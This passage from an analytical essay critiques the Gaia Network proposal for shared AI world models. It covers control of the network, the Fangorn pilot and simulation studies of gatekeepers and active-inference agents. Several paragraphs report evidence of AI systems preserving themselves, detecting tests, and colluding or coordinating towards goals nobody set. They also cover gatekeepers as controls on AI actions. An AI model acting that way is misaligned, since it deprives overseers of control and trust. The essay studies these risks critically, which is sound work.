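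Leventov thought that shared models mattered for general AI because such systems would reason and act much faster than people. People would need to write constraints and commitments in terms of a common model and have a way to enforce them. Otherwise, he expected the AI systems to reach arrangements among themselves that might leave no place for humans.

Kaufmann agreed, but replied that an ungrounded AI would not even be safe for itself. Human groups have ways of staying in touch with reality, such as removing leaders who lose touch with it, but a single AI system might have none. He imagined an AI that can discuss data centres in the abstract but has no model of the one it runs in. It might pursue a plan that kills the technicians, or warms the oceans so much that its cooling fails.

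That example has become less convincing. Bengio and colleagues cite growing evidence that AI systems try to preserve themselves and can detect when someone is testing them, which requires some model of their own situation. An AI could still be disastrously wrong about its supply of power or spare parts, which would give it a reason to consult a better model but not to obey a gatekeeper that blocked its plans.

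Leventov's version has more to do with safety, but it depends on enforcement, and nothing in the Gaia protocol would compel an AI developer to send its system's actions through the network. Scientist AI has the same limitation, since it can only guard systems whose operators install it.

### Who would control a decentralised network?

Kaufmann and Leventov argue that having many hosts protects against concentrated power. Hosting a model does give Ada real control, because she can correct her farm's model, refuse a bad prior or leave the network. But a few people or organizations could still end up with several other kinds of control.

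Someone has to maintain the Gaia Ontology, the network's shared dictionary, and revise the protocol as the network grows. If the ontology's entry for soil health measures carbon but not insects, every farm that uses it will optimise for carbon. To speed up learning, Kaufmann's team suggested science hubs that would distribute reference models and combine members' posteriors. Members could ignore a hub, but most would probably accept its defaults, and a dominant hub would resemble the global aggregator that made learning worse in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

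Access to data would also be unequal. If a food company can query its suppliers' models and these reveal the farms' costs, the company could estimate the lowest price each farm would accept, while each farm sees only its own position. The company's decision engine might then search for the cheapest contract the farmers will sign instead of one that suits everyone. Farmers who depend on one buyer may not feel free to refuse it access.

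Computing power is another bottleneck. One farm's model may run on a laptop, but simulating thousands of scenarios across a supply chain takes much more. Even LawZero, a well-funded non-profit, has needed outside help. Nvidia donated computing resources to it in July (LawZero, 2026), and Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the new money will help to establish a Canadian computing partnership.

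Kaufmann and Leventov compare the decision engines to regulators that could tell businesses to change how they model risks, and sometimes break up organisations or create new ones. They present this as an advantage over Open Agency Architecture, which in their view leaves it unclear who would carry out its plans and whether it implies a planned economy. But existing regulators get such powers from legislatures and answer to courts. Kaufmann and Leventov have not answered the largest question, which is who would authorise a decision engine to use these powers and how a company could appeal. Spreading the models across millions of hosts would do little to limit the power of whoever ran the engine.

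### Collusion, generality and liability

The authors acknowledge that AI agents on the network could collude against people. They believe careful design could rule this out with high confidence, and cite six general principles from the AI researcher Eric Drexler, but say the principles still need formal theorems. Shared records would help investigators see what agents did on the network, but would reveal less about agreements that agents reached elsewhere.

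The problem has become more pressing since Kaufmann and Leventov wrote. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discussed recent incidents in which AI agents had coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. Building systems centrally does not fully solve the problem, because Bengio and colleagues prove their safety result for a single predictor and leave open whether it holds when several interact. Agents from different organisations add a further difficulty because, as Ammann points out, a party receiving another's proof of safety needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system actually in use.

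Competition could make the agents more dangerous. If a more general agent gives better advice about a farm, its owner can earn more from it, and competitors will have to make their agents more general too. Kaufmann and Leventov admit that the network's open market, which they regard as its main strength, would create stronger pressure to turn Gaia agents into general AI. They call this a possible extra risk compared with Open Agency Architecture, and have not decided whether general AI systems should be allowed to join.

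Ownership and liability are equally unsettled. The designers' open questions include whether a Gaia agent may own money or physical resources, who may create an agent to represent a group, who is legally responsible for what it does, and who may shut it down. Suppose a decision engine recommends a herbicide using figures from 40 contributors, and the herbicide poisons a neighbour's well. Provenance records could show whose figures mattered most, but a court would still have to decide whether the farmer, the engine's operator or a contributor was liable, and its decision would affect who was willing to publish a model. The designers expect the network to need traditional governance for a very long time, "if not forever".

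## What the pilot and the simulations showed

Kaufmann and collaborators have run one field pilot and published two simulation studies relevant to the network's claimed benefits. The pilot used an early version of Digital Gaia's software to advise people. The simulations, one of cars on a highway and one of two agents looking for food, did not use it.

### The Fangorn pilot

The 2023 Fangorn prototype estimated how farming and conservation projects were affecting their land. Digital Gaia's main partner in the pilot was Savimbo, a science and conservation organisation that manages community-led agroecology projects in Colombia. Donors and carbon credit buyers want evidence that such projects achieve the promised results, so a trustworthy estimate could help a project raise money.

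Each Fangorn node represented one piece of land. The team built the models by using ChatGPT with GPT-4 to turn research papers, field reports and experts' knowledge into code that described how the land changes and which quantities are uncertain. A node combined a project's own reports with public satellite data, estimated the unknown quantities and predicted the land's future state. If the model supported it, the node also recommended actions. The output was a versioned assessment of the project's past and expected performance, in a form that other software could check.

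The nodes also shared what they learned. Kaufmann's whitepaper calls the method partial pooling, in which each site keeps its own estimate but moves it towards the average for comparable sites. In the simplest case, the result is

w × (site's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (average across sites), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here σ is the standard error of the site's own estimate and τ is how much the true values vary between sites. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site's data suggest its trees store 1.4 tonnes of carbon per hectare each year, with a standard error of 0.4, while the average site stores 1.0. If τ is 0.2, w is 0.2 and the site's estimate drops to 1.08. If τ is 0.8, w is 0.8 and the estimate drops only to 1.32. The estimate for a site with little data therefore depends heavily on the other sites when they are similar, and much less when they vary widely.

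Digital Gaia already had a rule covering some of the promised provenance. It asked contributors to *GaiaHub*, its public code repository from 2023, to give a source for every structural assumption and every prior. The policy ranked datasets with a documented origin first, then published articles, then written statements from identifiable experts. It had no category for a figure that GPT-4 supplied from memory, so someone would have had to trace the figure to one of these sources.

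The repository also shows that the work was at an early stage. Its only ready-made test environment modelled an indoor hemp farm in Virginia. The agroforestry environment, the closest match to Savimbo's projects, was not yet available. Kaufmann and Leventov offered the Fangorn demo, source code and notebooks on request.

Kaufmann, who posts on the forum as Kaufmann Nedal, wrote that the pilot "worked so well" that users kept calling to ask for a production-ready version, but Digital Gaia did not have the money to build one. He also claimed that the pilot had validated the first two steps of a four-step theory of growth. In the first step, farmers get recommendations based on published science, with reasons they can check. In the second, their results improve the estimates for everyone who joins later. In the third, the remaining uncertainty is supposed to attract scientists, and in the fourth,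 the models are supposed to spread to related businesses such as greenhouses.

The calls from users are decent evidence for the first step, but the second needs a different kind. The team could have tested it by leaving out one site, predicting its results with and without the other sites' data, and comparing the errors. Kaufmann and Leventov's account includes no such comparison. It also omits the number of sites and any check of predictions against later measurements, so a reader can't tell whether Fangorn's estimates were accurate or whether sharing data improved them.

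The projects may also have had a reason to misreport, because they supplied some of the data for assessments that could affect their own funding. Satellite images might reveal that a forest is missing, but they wouldn't reveal an invented soil sample. The pilot can't show how an open network would handle unknown participants, because it lacked finished trust models and free-energy credit, which *Gaia Network: An Illustrated Primer* counts among the "hard parts".

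### Did the users need a network?

A commenter on the first Gaia post raised a more basic doubt, asking what Gaia would add when people could already build all the suggested tools without it. The commenter wanted a story in which a particular person building a particular AI tool runs into a difficulty that Gaia then removes, or, even better, confirmation from someone who had built such a tool and faced that difficulty.

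Kaufmann answered that his company had talked to people in agriculture, climate and conservation and concluded that they lacked a transparent, unbiased way to measure and verify environmental impact. He blamed this for massive underinvestment in conservation, and argued that closed commercial systems could not solve the problem because outsiders could not verify their reasoning.

Another reply described a hypothetical start-up with a nutrition app that wants to sell anonymised data to hedge funds. At present it must negotiate with each fund separately and has no principled way to set a price. On Gaia, it would publish a description of the data, and the network would find buyers and pay a fair price. According to the reply, this sounds just like Numerai Signals, an existing service, but Gaia would not be limited to the stock market.

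Kaufmann identified a plausible obstacle, but he didn't show that removing it requires a network. He says the first farmers benefited from day one because their models started from published literature and field reports. Well-documented open-source software could give them the same benefit. The network would add a benefit of its own only when other members' data improved the estimates, and there are no published measurements of that from the pilot.

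Leventov conceded that early members would gain little, but he expected a shared protocol to become worthwhile later by sparing companies from arranging every exchange of information separately, much as SWIFT does for bank transfers. The pilot was far too small to test that, or the claim that a transparent network would give rogue AI systems fewer opportunities to act. It also did not test whether a gatekeeper can control an AI system, because Fangorn advised people and could not block anyone's actions.

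### Gatekeepers in simulated traffic

Walters and colleagues tested the gatekeeper claim in a controlled experiment, though only in a simple simulator. They put 24 cars on a highway. Twelve were background traffic, programmed to change lanes aggressively. The other 12 were study cars, which could drive either aggressively or defensively. Both styles followed fixed rules and involved no machine learning.

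In one condition, four of the study cars had gatekeepers that could switch them between the two styles, while the other eight always drove aggressively. In another, all 12 had gatekeepers. For comparison, the team also ran the simulation with all 12 cars driving aggressively and with all 12 driving defensively. Each condition had 1,200 runs of up to 80 steps.

A car scored well if it stayed near a target speed, avoided collisions and kept a safe distance. For each nearby car, the distance score fell in proportion to

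(w² + ζ) / (2^m × d),

where d is the distance between the cars, m is how many lanes apart they are, w is how fast they are closing on each other, and ζ is a fixed penalty for being close at all. Each extra lane of separation halves the penalty. The loss is the total score with its sign reversed.

Every five steps, the gatekeepers simulated 128 possible futures, each ten steps long, and estimated the risk. In the general theory, the risk at each step is

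G = −E[ln p̃(o)] ± H/β.

The preference distribution p̃ gives high probability to outcomes stakeholders want, so the first term is large when bad outcomes are likely. H is an uncertainty term weighted by β. The formula penalises uncertain futures with a plus sign and rewards exploration with a minus sign. Walters and colleagues suggest the plus sign for safety-critical uses.

The experiment used neither version. The team made p̃ proportional to e^(−β × loss), so that −ln p̃ is simply β × loss plus a constant. They then dropped H because the gatekeepers could observe the whole environment. What remained was

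risk = Σ γ^t × E[loss at step t],

where γ gives later steps less weight. This is ordinary discounted expected loss, as the paper acknowledges, so the experiment doesn't test whether free energy is a better measure of risk. Walters and colleagues expect the full formula to matter when gatekeepers can see only part of their surroundings.

Each gatekeeper then replaced its own car's risk with the average for its neighbourhood. It switched the car to defensive driving when this average rose above 2.2 and back to aggressive driving when it fell below 1.8. The gap between the two thresholds stopped cars from constantly switching styles. If a car had a risk of 1.7 and two neighbours had risks of 2.6 and 2.9, the average would be 2.4, so the car would drive defensively even though its own risk was low.

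With all 12 gatekeepers, the average loss fell below that of both comparison conditions around step 25. At that stage, the cars were nearly as fast as the aggressive drivers and kept almost as safe a distance as the defensive ones. Collisions matched those in the all-defensive condition for the first half of the run, then diverged. With four gatekeepers, collisions were only slightly less common than under aggressive driving.

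The result with 12 gatekeepers is good evidence for the narrow claim that a gatekeeper with an accurate simulator can choose usefully between two known ways of driving. The gatekeepers needed only the single loss figure, not access to the cars' full set of sensors.

### The claim about a few gatekeepers

In the paper's abstract, Walters and colleagues go further and claim that gatekeepers "even at low penetration, can generate significant positive externalities" for safety, which here would mean benefits to cars without gatekeepers. To demonstrate such a benefit, they would need separate results for the eight unguarded study cars, and preferably for the background traffic too.

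The paper doesn't report separate crash results for cars with and without gatekeepers. Its text describes tracking four cars with gatekeepers for collisions, while its chart counts the runs in which a study car had crashed. The small improvement with four gatekeepers may therefore have gone entirely to the cars that had them. Going from four gatekeepers to 12 made the roads safer overall, but that would also happen if each gatekeeper protected only its own car. Four gatekeepers covered a third of the study cars and a sixth of all traffic, which is not an especially low share.

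The experiment also can't show how much sharing risk estimates helped, because the paper includes no condition with the averaging across neighbours switched off. That averaging was the part of the design closest to the Gaia Network. Every gatekeeper reported honestly, and the team did not test adversaries, provenance records or learned models shared between members.

The gatekeepers' task was unusually easy because they could simulate the actual workings of their world. A farm's decision engine would have to use an estimated model. Rare disasters would be even harder to predict. If an action has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, there is about a 28% chance that none of 128 independent simulations will include it. For a disaster with a 0.1% chance, that rises to 88%. Running more simulations would help, but this experiment already needed 256 simulated steps for every real one. The code is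 public, so other researchers could add harder tests.

### Two agents looking for food

The closest thing to a test of collective sensemaking predates the Gaia Network. In *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (2021), Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor placed two simulated agents on a ring of 60 cells. Neither agent knows its own position. At each step, it receives a chemical signal that is either on or off, and it can stay put or move one cell. It can also detect how far away its partner is and how the partner last moved. One agent senses the signal well and the other very badly, with sensitivity settings of 0.99 and 0.05. Each has two food targets, one shared with its partner and one private.

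Using active inference, each agent picks the move that best closes the gap between where it believes it is and where it aims to be, then updates its belief. Kaufmann and colleagues tested two additional abilities. The first, theory of mind, lets the weak agent learn from its partner's behaviour. If the strong agent has stopped moving, it has probably found food, and the weak agent can work out its own position from the distance between them. The second, goal alignment, changes what both agents aim for:

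target preferences = shared preferences + (1 − γ) × private preferences.

The private target counts as much as the shared one when γ is 0 and not at all when γ is 1. The team ran each combination of abilities 180 times, starting three times from every cell. They scored the group by its free energy, which is lower when the agents get closer to the shared food.

| Abilities | Weak agent's search | Group score |
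|---|---|---|
| Neither | Slow and inaccurate | Baseline |
| Theory of mind only | Faster than baseline | No apparent improvement |
| Goal alignment only | Slower than with theory of mind only | Better than baseline |
| Both | Clearly improved | Best |

The result for theory of mind alone is the most relevant to the Gaia Network, which would mainly share information. Better information helped the weak agent find food, but it didn't help the group, because both agents still went to their private targets about half the time. Similarly, a farmer and a food company could agree completely about the soil and still want different contracts.

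The benefit of goal alignment is partly built into the test. If the group is scored on reaching the shared food, removing the private targets will tend to raise its score. Kaufmann and colleagues stress that collective intelligence emerged from the agents' interactions without outside incentives. But in the published version of *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, they acknowledge that they assigned the shared goals themselves, and they leave the question of how such goals could emerge for future work. Each agent also knows its partner's goals, whereas people negotiating a contract or treaty often hide theirs.

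The model's "collective" consists of many copies of the same pair, each in a separate world, and no pair communicates with another, so the model does not contain a large group. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that too much theory of mind could lead to "the blind leading the blind", with a weak agent following an overconfident partner to the wrong place. The simulations did not test this, because the weak agent's partner was always a good guide. The results were similar when the weak agent's setting was raised from 0.2 to 0.5.

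Other researchers have since taken up the general approach. The 2022 overview *Applying the Free Energy Principle to Complex Adaptive Systems* describes the model as a potential workbench for simulating collective intelligence. *Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (2024) uses active inference to model moving groups such as schools of fish, and finds that members' beliefs about uncertainty can affect how accurately the group decides. In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) examine how individuals' models relate to one that emerges for the whole group. None of these projects repeats the 2021 experiment, and no independent replication has been found, although the experiment's code is public.
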